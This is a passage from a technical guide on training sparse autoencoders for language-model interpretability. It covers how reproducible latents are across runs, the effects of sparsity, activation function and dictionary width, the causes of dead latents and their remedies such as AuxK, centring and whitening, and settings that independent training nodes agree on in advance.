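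Training longer has limited benefits, however. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The fraction of unstable latents, those that reappear in at most 5% of other runs, fell early and then flattened at about 8%. The fraction of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly. With the 1 billion tokens used in their standard comparison, 9.8% of latents were unstable, so training on ten times as much data lowered that fraction by less than two percentage points.

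A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps to explain why more data might not be enough. They show that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges, as the amount of data grows, to the same encoder and decoder directions as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs minimize the same objective.
2. Both have enough data that the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution.
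3. Training actually gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. Only one set of directions achieves that lowest loss, apart from reordering.

The first two conditions mean that both runs effectively minimize the same function, the third means that both get near a minimum, and the fourth means that there is only one minimum. Both dictionaries are therefore close to the same minimum, so they must be close to each other.

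In the GPT-2 experiments, every SAE was trained with the same objective on the same data, so the first two conditions were met. If the 8% plateau is real and not just a very slow decline, then either training gets stuck before reaching the best solution or there are several equally good ones, and more tokens wouldn't fix either problem.

Training on 500 million to 1 billion tokens per node looks sensible for models of this size. Below that range, agreement still rises quickly with more tokens. Above it, ten times as much training brings a gain that a small change in another setting could cancel.

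### Dictionary width and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as they added latents, with everything else held constant. They write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Consistent with this, a 2025 study of reasoning models reported a 93% match for a dictionary of only 15 latents. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds, in SAEs that were smaller than theirs and used ReLU instead of TopK. High agreement is much easier to get when a dictionary has room only for the most prominent directions, so a node could raise its agreement score just by shrinking its dictionary.

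Gerasimov and colleagues got a more mixed result from TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. On layer 10 of GPT-2, the stable fraction fell from 48% to 43% as the dictionary grew, in line with Paulo and Belrose. On layer 4, it rose from 34% to 39%, and the unstable fraction dropped from 22% to 9%. The largest change was on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable fraction rose from 6% at the smallest width to 10% at the middle one and 47% at the largest.

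Part of the conflict may come from the scoring. Under the best-match rule of Gerasimov and colleagues, a larger dictionary gives each latent more possible matches, while under the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, extra latents can compete for the same match. One-to-one pairing also can't match every latent when nodes use different widths. Even if every latent in a 16,384-latent dictionary had a perfect match, three quarters of a 65,536-latent dictionary would be left unpaired.

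The layer also changes the expected score. At 16,384 latents, the unstable fraction on GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia 160M and lower overlap at the early layers and the last one. They also compared SAEs trained on the output of a layer's feedforward block with SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that every block adds to. The SAEs on the feedforward output overlapped more in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia. No layer is the right one in general, and each layer needs its own pass mark.

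Small differences in these figures, such as a seven-point gap in the stable fraction, aren't good evidence of a real difference between nodes. Gerasimov and colleagues report two sets of results for what appears to be the same GPT-2 setup at layer 7, one with 9.8% unstable and 52% stable latents and the other with 8.0% and 45%.

### Sparsity level and activation function

Both groups found that allowing more active latents per token reduces agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues also show what sparser SAEs lose in return. All the SAEs below have 16,384 latents and take activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 as input. Latents not counted in the last two columns reappeared in some runs but not others.

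| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
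| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU with an L1 penalty gives by far the most reproducible latents, but it explains less of the variance with 62 active latents per token than TopK does with 32. TopK and BatchTopK give almost identical results, so it makes little difference whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the hard limit probably makes the latents less reproducible. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, which rules out some solutions that would work at only one value. It falls between ReLU and TopK on both reproducibility and reconstruction.

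JumpReLU is the most attractive option for nodes that need both high explained variance and stable latents. With 93 active latents it matches the explained variance of TopK with 80, but 3.8% of its latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK, and 60% are stable, compared with 50%. The pattern is the same at about 88% explained variance, where JumpReLU uses 58 active latents and TopK 48. JumpReLU needs ten or so more active latents per token, which seems worthwhile for the added stability. These results come from one layer of one small model, though, and the table counts only decoder matches.

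Studies disagree on whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose's results and the Ghosh experiments agree with the table, but Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in their settings. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. All nodes should use the same activation function and match the number of active latents that each SAE actually uses, since a penalty weight that gives 60 active latents on one node's data may give 80 on another's.

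### Penalties and constraints on the weights

Several groups have changed the training method to make runs agree. The simplest change is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds λ times the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. Many recipes already fix the length of the decoder vectors at 1, in which case the penalty affects only the encoder. With the penalty, a latent shrinks to zero if it reduces the reconstruction error by less than its weights add to the loss.

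On TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, this raised the strictly shared fraction of surviving latents from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds. It also destroyed about 90% of the dictionary. At 40 active latents per token, 1,699 latents survived. ("Surviving" here means that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1, which is not the same as firing on some stretch of text.)

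The tenfold gain is in the proportion of latents that two runs have in common. The penalty only roughly doubles their number, from at most about 330 (under 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), and removes most of the other latents. Jedryszek and Crook, who ran the experiments, suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones, but they didn't test this. The surviving latents were better at steering the model's output when added to its activations, with a success rate of 13.0% against 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. These rates include only latents for which an automatic method could produce a valid description. The method failed for 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised SAE and for none from the ordinary one.

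Aligned training ties each encoder vector to its decoder vector more directly. Brzozowski and Chung start from the dot product of the two, which they call the alignment score. Suppose one latent has to reconstruct an activation x = v·d, where d is its decoder vector, and there are no offsets. The encoder vector e must then recover v, so e · x = v, which requires e · d = 1. In ordinary SAEs, many latents score near 1 and a substantial group score near 0. Latents with low scores tend to be the ones that a second SAE doesn't also learn.

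The method makes every score exactly 1. Training adjusts a free vector z for each latent, and the encoder vector comes from the formula

e = z + d (1 − z · d) / ‖d‖²

For the slant latent in the toy SAE, d is (0.6, 0.8). If z is (1, 0), z · d is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1. Adding 0.4 × d gives e = (1.24, 0.32), and e · d = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in every direction at right angles to d, so the constraint is looser than weight tying, which makes them identical. Weight tying reduced dead latents in their tests but made reconstruction worse.

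Aligned training improved reconstruction on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B at all three dictionary sizes that Brzozowski and Chung tried, and it added no new settings to tune. It also cut dead latents to nearly zero, from about 20% in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. To measure agreement, they plotted the mean best decoder cosine between two seeds during training, using SAEs with 65,536 latents. The aligned SAEs agreed more throughout, and the gap appeared early. Some of that gain may come from having fewer dead latents, which lower the average, and the score doesn't measure whether the encoders agree. Still, aligned training is the only method here that improved reconstruction on real language models while raising agreement, and if I had to pick one for a group of nodes to test first, I would pick it.

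Ordinary squared error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so training only weakly constrains their exact position. Gerasimov and colleagues tried dividing the error in each direction by a power of the activation variance there, which gives low-variance directions more weight. This reduced the fraction of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance. In their comparison, the only method that avoided this trade-off was pooling latents from several finished SAEs, and a node can't do that with a single run.

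### Ordered latents

Wang and colleagues attack the arbitrary order of latents. Their ordered SAE learns to reconstruct an activation from its first latent alone, from its first two, from its first three and so on:

L = Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

Here x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction that uses only the first ℓ latents, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. Latent 1 is used in every reconstruction and the last latent in only one, so training puts the most useful directions first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a handful of lengths and don't constrain the order of latents within each group.

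If the latents are ordered, nodes could in principle skip the matching step, because latent 50 on one node should correspond to latent 50 on another. Wang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true directions in the true order if the data are noiseless sums of a few non-negative features, the features differ in how often they occur, and the sparse solution is unique. Real activations are unlikely to meet all these conditions.

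On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average matched cosine between two runs of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Their average cosine with the true features was 0.81 instead of 0.48, and the order of their latents had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true order, against 0.02. Their reconstruction was also better, which surprised Wang and colleagues. In a second artificial test, modelled on the one by Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives and kept a better order, but had a higher reconstruction error.

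The result was weaker on Gemma-2-2B. With 4,096 latents at layer 12, ordered SAEs kept their order better than Matryoshka SAEs did, but their average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. Their agreement was higher only at the start of the dictionary, up to a point somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar loss. The method therefore suits comparing a short list of important latents across nodes when the rest can be ignored. The nodes would have to fix the length of that list before training, because otherwise each could pick the cut-off that gives it the best score.

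### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

An archetypal SAE requires every decoder vector to be a weighted average of cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The centres come from k-means clustering on a sample of activations. A relaxed version also lets each vector move a small distance δ away from its average. The constraint is meant to tie the dictionary to the data so that different runs don't diverge.

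The shared starting decoder that Brzozowski and Chung objected to comes from these centres. The usual implementation starts each decoder vector exactly on one of them, and k-means returns the same centres for the same data and seed. To separate the effects of the constraint and the starting decoder, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with and without each, on image activations from DINOv2 and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Lower distances in the table mean closer agreement.

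| Training method | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The archetypal SAEs agree better than ordinary SAEs with random starts because they share a k-means start, while the archetypal constraint reduces agreement. Ordinary TopK SAEs with the same k-means start agree better still, and they reconstruct the activations better. When Brzozowski and Chung switched off the constraint in the archetypal code, they got the same numbers as in the last row, as expected, because the two models are then mathematically the same.

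The runs with different starting decoders, described earlier, support the same conclusion. The archetypal SAEs began 0.88 apart and drew together, but more slowly than ordinary ones. Tracking the distance during training is a stronger test than comparing finished dictionaries, because if two runs begin apart and end up close, the data must have drawn them together. Nodes can run this test by saving their dictionaries at regular intervals and plotting the distance over time. If the curve is flat and near zero from the first step, the nodes never had different dictionaries.

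Brzozowski and Chung's critique is limited to images from a single class, rabbits, and one layer of one language model, and they used the original settings without searching for better ones. They also allow for other uses of archetypal SAEs, whose decoder vectors are easier to relate to data points. For language models, however, the loss in reconstruction quality looks serious. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they couldn't get competitive reconstruction on text.

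### What nodes should fix in advance

Some settings should be identical on every node so that they can't cause differences in score. Others should differ on purpose, because agreement between runs is only informative if they had a real chance to disagree. The table gives a starting point, based on the evidence above and on judgement where that evidence is limited.

| Setting | What the nodes should agree on | Reason |
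|---|---|---|
| Model, layer and place in the layer | The same on every node | On GPT-2, the unstable fraction ranges from 3% to 22% depending on the layer |
| Seed | A different one on each node, published afterwards | A common seed can make dictionaries agree by default |
| Starting weights | The same rule, but no common dictionary or k-means centres | A shared start explains the archetypal result |
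| Text and filters | The same mixture of text and the same rules for dropping activations | Filtering changes the distribution even when the text is the same |
| Data order | Shared only when the aim is to isolate the seed | Most published figures assume a shared order and are probably too high for independent nodes |
| Token budget | The same, ideally 500 million tokens or more | Agreement keeps rising long after reconstruction levels off |
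| Dictionary width | The same number of latents | One-to-one matching can't pair every latent when widths differ |
| Active latents per token | The same measured average, as low as acceptable reconstruction allows | More active latents mean less agreement |
| Activation function | The same one, with JumpReLU a reasonable default | It gave more stable latents than TopK at equal explained variance |
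| Methods that raise agreement | All nodes or none, with the settings written down | Some methods raise the score mainly by shrinking the dictionary |
| Runs per node | At least two, with different seeds | The overlap within a node gives a baseline for the overlap between nodes |

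## Keeping latents alive during training

Two nodes that both train a dictionary of 16,384 latents can finish with very different numbers of live latents. Dead latents waste capacity and distort agreement scores, which the next section corrects for. Preventing latents from dying is easier than reviving them, and the right method depends on why they die.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. When a latent outputs zero on a token, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a slight change to its encoder vector leaves the output at zero, so neither its encoder vector nor its decoder vector gets a gradient from that token. If the latent outputs zero on every token, its weights stop changing, and it can fire again only if the rest of the SAE changes.

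In the toy SAE, "up" has a value of 4 on the activation (2, 4), but it doesn't fire because the value of "slant" is 0.4 higher. "Up" gets no gradient that would close this small gap, so it will fire there only if updates to "slant" bring that latent's value below 4.

Dead latents are most common in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they used no remedy, and reconstruction was substantially worse. They also cite an Anthropic SAE from 2024 in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were live. By initializing the encoder to match the decoder and adding an extra loss term, they cut the dead share to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, which still left more than a million dead latents.

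### Why many latents are dead before training starts

The same training settings can keep latents alive on one model but not on another. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace most of the difference to the average activation.

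A latent's pre-activation is its value before σ sets most values to zero. With w as the encoder vector and μ as the average activation, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

A latent's input before the activation function is the sum of a shift that is the same for every token and a signal that depends on the token. Suppose one coordinate of every activation is about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every token and always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only latents with a weight near zero on that coordinate respond to the content of the text.

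In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one latent fired on 99.3% of samples and had a poor automatic description. A large shift is only one possible cause of such frequent firing.

Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ here is the list of standard deviations of the activation's coordinates. A high γ means that shifts are much larger than signals, and latents can then die in two ways. A latent is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no token brings it above zero. It is dead by TopK if it gets above zero but never ranks among the k largest.

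Both rates can be predicted from γ. Before training, the encoder vectors are random directions of length 1, and the product of a random direction with a fixed vector follows roughly a bell curve. In d dimensions, the shifts have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d and the signals one of ‖σ‖/√d. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest signal that a latent receives is about C = 4.26 standard deviations, so a latent with a shift further below zero than that never fires. Dividing this limit by the spread of the shifts cancels d and gives

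P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

TopK sets a higher bar. When γ is large, the k latents with the largest shifts win on nearly every token, so any other latent has to reach the level that only a fraction k/n of the n shifts exceed. That level is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero, so

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This rate includes the latents that never get above zero, because they can't reach the higher bar either.

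With γ = 5, k = 64 and n = 8,192, C/γ is 0.85 and t_k is 2.42. The first formula gives Φ(−0.85), or about 20%. The second gives Φ(1.57), or about 94%, which leaves only about 480 of the 8,192 latents live when training begins. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 | Latents left live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 480 |
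| 10 | 34% | 98% | 190 |
| 20 | 42% | 99% | 110 |

The share that never gets above zero levels off at 50%, because a random shift is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of live latents falls toward 64.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. With no parameters fitted to these data, the rank correlation between γ and the measured death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths where activations have occasional extreme values. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, which kept alive latents that the formula counts as dead.

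### Two speeds of recovery

Many of these latents become active again during training. In an experiment by Simon and colleagues on artificial activations with γ set to 20, latents that were dead by TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps. The few live latents first grew large enough to reproduce the average activation and then shrank, which lowered the value the others needed to reach the top k.

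Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps (about 8 billion tokens). Only the decoder offset c can bring them back. Many SAEs subtract c from the activation before encoding it, so the shift disappears as c approaches μ. When Simon and colleagues froze c at its starting value, none of these latents recovered.

The offset c learns slowly for two reasons. An encoder weight's gradient is multiplied by the activation, so it grows with the size of the average activation μ, but the offset's gradient doesn't. Also, once the live latents reproduce μ, little error remains for c to correct. With every other weight frozen, c reached about 99% of μ in 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only about 87% after a million.

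The fast recovery also kills some latents. As the live latents shrink, some drop below zero and get stuck there. At γ = 20, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at γ = 30 they offset nearly all of them. Above γ = 30, 75% to 90% of latents remained dead after 2 million steps.

γ alone doesn't determine how long recovery takes. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's average activation is 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

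The 500 million to 1 billion tokens suggested earlier come to between 120,000 and 240,000 steps at the batch size of 4,096 that Simon and colleagues used. That is roughly enough for the fast recovery but far too few for the slow one. In three real models with high γ, the offset had moved less than 0.3% of the way to the average after 100,000 steps.

### Reviving dead latents

Several methods revive dead latents by giving them a gradient or replacing their weights. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives each dead latent new weights pointing toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. A latent reset late in training has few tokens left to train on, and undertrained latents match poorly between runs. Resampling should therefore stop well before training ends.

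Ghost gradients, an Anthropic method from 2024, build a second reconstruction from the dead latents and train them on it. The method uses the exponential of the pre-activation, which is never exactly zero but is tiny for strongly negative values (about 0.00005 at −10). Simon and colleagues suspect that these tiny values are why ghost gradients helped with latents killed by a heavy sparsity penalty but not with those killed by a large average activation.

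*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes a bug in its first implementation of ghost gradients. The bug went unnoticed because shrinking the dictionary at the same time also reduced the number of dead latents, which made ghost gradients appear to work. The post also reports that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training kept alive latents that would otherwise have died early.

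The most common remedy now is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, known as AuxK. It asks the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed:

1. Compute the error e = x − x̂ left by the ordinary reconstruction.
2. Among the dead latents, pick those with the largest pre-activations and decode them to get ê.
3. Add a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss.

In the toy SAE, the slanted reconstruction of (2, 4) leaves an error of (−0.64, 0.48). AuxK gives the "up" latent the gradient it lacked, which turns its decoder vector from (0, 1) toward that error.

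*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a current recipe in which a latent counts as dead after 10 million activations without firing, and the extra loss uses up to 256 dead latents with a weight of 1/32. No run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. The extra loss also trains the offset that all latents share, so it can affect live latents too. All the runs in this comparison used the same auxiliary coefficient, calculated from their combined dead counts, so a run with more dead latents didn't get a stronger push than the others.

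AuxK can greatly reduce the number of dead latents on language models. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), ordinary SAEs trained without it on three layers of Qwen3-8B ended with 61%, 83% and 78% of latents dead. With it, almost none were dead. Simon and colleagues avoided dead latents on every language model they tried, but those were smaller models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, so their result may not carry over to larger ones.

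AuxK also reduced dead latents where a good starting point had not been enough. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs for a medical search system on embeddings, vectors that each summarize a whole passage of text. Their SAE on embeddings from Google's Gemini had 9,216 latents, with 64 active per passage. Even with a centred offset and a matched encoder at the start, 2,713 latents (29%) never fired on the training data. AuxK reduced this to 38, averaged over three seeds. With 128 active latents, it reduced the number from 1,296 to 184. Search results didn't improve, however. They stayed about the same on the training collection, and on five other collections they were worse in three of ten comparisons and about the same in the rest. Having fewer dead latents is therefore weak evidence on its own that an SAE has become more useful.

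In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs trained with AuxK still had nearly dead latents when very few latents were active per input. These latents fired occasionally, but far less often than once per dead-latent window, which may mean that training had settled into a poor solution. A version of AuxK adapted to Matryoshka SAEs left fewer of them.

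The second weakness is that AuxK usually gives no gradient to latents that are dead by ReLU, because it sets negative pre-activations to zero before decoding. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly helps by keeping latents from falling below zero during the fast recovery. On ESM3 layer 24, where γ is about 8, it reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to 25%. In their worst cases, the share stayed at 75% or higher even with AuxK.

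*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) uses a leaky rectifier in the auxiliary step, which lets a small part of each negative value through instead of zeroing it. In a test on artificial data, this gave a gradient to latents that had received none under ReLU. The test does not show that such latents recover on a real model with a large average activation.

### Starting with live latents

It is usually better to start training with most latents live. Gao and colleagues initialize each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, so that every latent detects the direction it writes. This initialization also raised agreement between runs in the handwritten-digit experiments described earlier. Anthropic also recommends choosing each latent's encoder offset so that the latent fires at a fixed rate when training begins. According to a summary by Sam Stevens, that rate is 10,000 divided by the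 number of latents, or about 15% of tokens for a dictionary of 65,536.

Mean-centring removes the shift by setting c to the average activation before training. Without any auxiliary loss, it cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3 layer 24, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

The surviving latents in centred SAEs were also better. Simon and colleagues checked ESM3's latents against 187 known biological concepts. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of them, and an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. On artificial data with γ at 40, the mean best cosine between the true features and the SAE's latents was 0.97 for centred SAEs and 0.38 for uncentred ones. Centring made little difference for models with low γ, such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

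How nodes compute the average affects how many latents are dead. On 4 of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pulled the ordinary average away from typical activations. Subtracting it from layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, raised the share of dead latents at the start of training from 55% to 89%. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, which a few extreme tokens barely move. With that centre, no latents in the layer were dead. The geometric median is also a safer choice for the subtraction advised earlier to prevent inflated scores.

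Nodes can reasonably share one centre computed from a common sample. Unlike the shared k-means start that made archetypal SAEs look reproducible, a shared centre doesn't put the same vectors into each node's dictionary. The runs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also share one centre and one scale factor.

Centring isn't enough when activations vary in only a few directions. The latents that point along those directions then take the top k places on every token. Four of the 4,096 directions in one layer of Evo1, a model of genomes, hold 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues measure this with the effective rank:

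effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component, with components ordered from most to least variance. Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. If one holds 99% of the variance and the other 1%, the effective rank is 1.06.

PCA whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance, is the strongest fix for dead latents. For each model, the table gives the share of latents that are dead before training in the layer where centring left the most dead latents, with 8,192 latents and k = 64.

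| Model and layer | Effective rank as a share of dimensions | No preprocessing | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. In their results, centring was enough for the DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion layers even though both fall below this cut-off, so it is only a warning sign. Counting dead latents after centring, before any training, shows whether whitening is needed and takes little compute.

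Whitening makes a direction with a thousandth of the variance of another count equally in the loss, so the SAE uses more of its capacity on low-variance directions. Partial whitening, which shrinks the differences in variance without removing them, can avoid some of this. On Evo1, it reduced the share of dead latents to zero at about 60% of full whitening. Whitening also changes the angles between decoder vectors, so nodes that use it should apply the same transformation, or convert their dictionaries back to the original space, before computing cosines.

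Active Subspace Initialization starts the latents inside the directions that carry most of the variance, without changing the activations. The interpretability team OpenMOSS proposed it in 2025. In the notes to its training library, *Language Model SAEs*, the team identifies low-rank activations as the key cause of dead latents in SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. Those outputs have effective ranks between 1,000 and 2,400. Simon and colleagues studied extreme cases with effective ranks between 3 and 31. The method worked on Evo1 only when they confined all the latents to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

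Most of these results are for TopK, but centring also helped JumpReLU, which the previous section suggested as a default. On one DINOv2-L layer, it cut the share of dead latents from 63% to zero. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, though, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents only because more than 640 latents fired per token, ten times the target. Nodes should therefore check how many latents fire per token as well as how many are live.

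Latents can also die later in training. A learning rate that is too high can make them overshoot and collapse. In one centred ReLU SAE, the strongest L1 penalty tested killed about 80% of latents. Lowering k during training can also kill latents. The OpenMOSS library offers a schedule that lowers k, so nodes that use it should track dead latents as k falls.

The optimizer can also contribute to dead latents. Adam, which most recipes use, keeps running averages of past gradients. These go stale while a latent is inactive, and when it fires again, they can cause an overly large update that makes it inactive again. SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages only for latents that received a gradient.

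### Training one SAE on several machines

A node with several machines often splits the training of a single SAE between them. In data parallelism, each machine, or worker, holds a full copy of the SAE and processes a different part of every batch. The workers average their gradients, so their copies stay identical. Averaging gradients doesn't synchronize the count of tokens since each latent last fired, because that count isn't a weight. Unless the training code pools these counts, a latent can be counted as dead on one worker and live on another.

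Suppose a latent fires at random, on average once every 5 million tokens, and is marked dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. With firing counts pooled across workers, the chance of wrongly marking it dead after one such window is e⁻², or about 14%. If eight workers each count only their own firings but advance the token counter by the tokens of all eight, each worker processes only 1.25 million tokens per window, and its chance of wrongly marking the latent dead rises to e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

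If each worker instead counts only its own tokens, workers can disagree about whether a latent is dead. Each worker's window closes after 10 million local tokens, by which time the group has processed 80 million and the latent has probably fired about 16 times. There is a 14% chance that none of those firings occurred in a given worker's tokens, so there is a 69% chance that at least one worker marks the latent dead while another marks it live.

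When workers disagree about whether a latent is dead, those that count it as dead add the AuxK gradient, and averaging applies it to every copy. This pushes a live latent toward the reconstruction error with a strength that depends on the number of machines. Resampling is worse because a worker that resets a latent on its own ends up with a different SAE from the others.

The remedy is to add up each latent's firings across workers after every step, reset its count of tokens since it last fired if it fired on any worker, and otherwise increase that count by the total number of tokens processed across workers. If the window is measured in steps, the number of tokens it covers also depends on the number of workers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a later signal instead of rebuilding their input), counts its window in optimizer steps. At 4,096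 tokens per step, 10 million tokens take about 2,440 steps. If eight workers each process 4,096 tokens per step, the same number of steps covers 80 million tokens.

Tensor parallelism avoids part of the problem by splitting the SAE itself across machines. The OpenMOSS library generates activations with data parallelism and trains the SAE with tensor parallelism. OpenMOSS's *Models* shows each machine loading only its own slice of the weights. OpenMOSS has since renamed the library, which is still under development, and OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* describes it as fully distributed. If the SAE is split by latent and every machine receives the whole batch, each latent's complete firing record is on one machine. The machines still have to combine their results to find the top k for each token and to choose the dead latents that AuxK will train.

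Printing each worker's dead-latent count at the same step tests a node's setup, whatever the library. Under data parallelism, the counts and the lists of dead latents should be identical across workers. Nodes training separate SAEs shouldn't pool firing counts, because the SAEs' latents aren't in the same order.

### A diagnostic order

Most of the checks are cheap and can be done before the main training run.

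1. **Measure γ and the effective rank** on a sample from the chosen layer, after normalizing each token's activation. Without this step, differences in length between tokens can hide the problem. On the vision model DINOv3-7B, the raw γ was lower in the layers with more deaths, the reverse of the true relationship.
2. **Centre the activations** on the geometric median. When γ is well below 1 it makes little difference, but it costs nothing at run time. Then run 100,000 tokens through the untrained SAE and count the dead latents.
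3. **Whiten only if many are still dead** and the effective rank is low. Try partial whitening first, and use the same transformation on every node.
4. **Start training** with a matched encoder, a gradual rise in the learning rate, and AuxK with pooled firing counts.
5. **Plot the live count during training**, and split the dead latents into those that never get above zero and those that never reach the top k. If the first group stays large, check the centring. If the second does, check the effective rank and give the run more time. If deaths rise after a healthy start, lower the learning rate or the sparsity penalty, or slow the schedule that reduces k.

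Each node should save its live latent count at every checkpoint, along with its window and preprocessing settings, so that researchers can tell whether a difference in live latents between nodes came from the model's activations or from the training recipe.

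## Correcting agreement scores for dead latents

Dead latents keep their vectors, so they enter every comparison between dictionaries. They usually lower an agreement score, but can raise it, for example when the nodes started from the same seed. Calculating the size of the effect requires the number of live latents at each node.

### A ceiling on the shared fraction

Suppose node A finishes training with 15,565 of its 16,384 latents live (95%) and node B with 11,469 (70%). One-to-one matching can then pair at most 11,469 live latents from each node. Even if every live latent in B had a perfect counterpart in A, the shared fraction would be 70%, and a check with a pass mark of 75% would reject both nodes.

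With best-match pairing, the maximum agreement score depends on the direction of the comparison. Up to 95% of A's latents could have a live match in B, since several can match the same latent, but at most 70% of B's latents could have one in A.

### Dilution and false agreement

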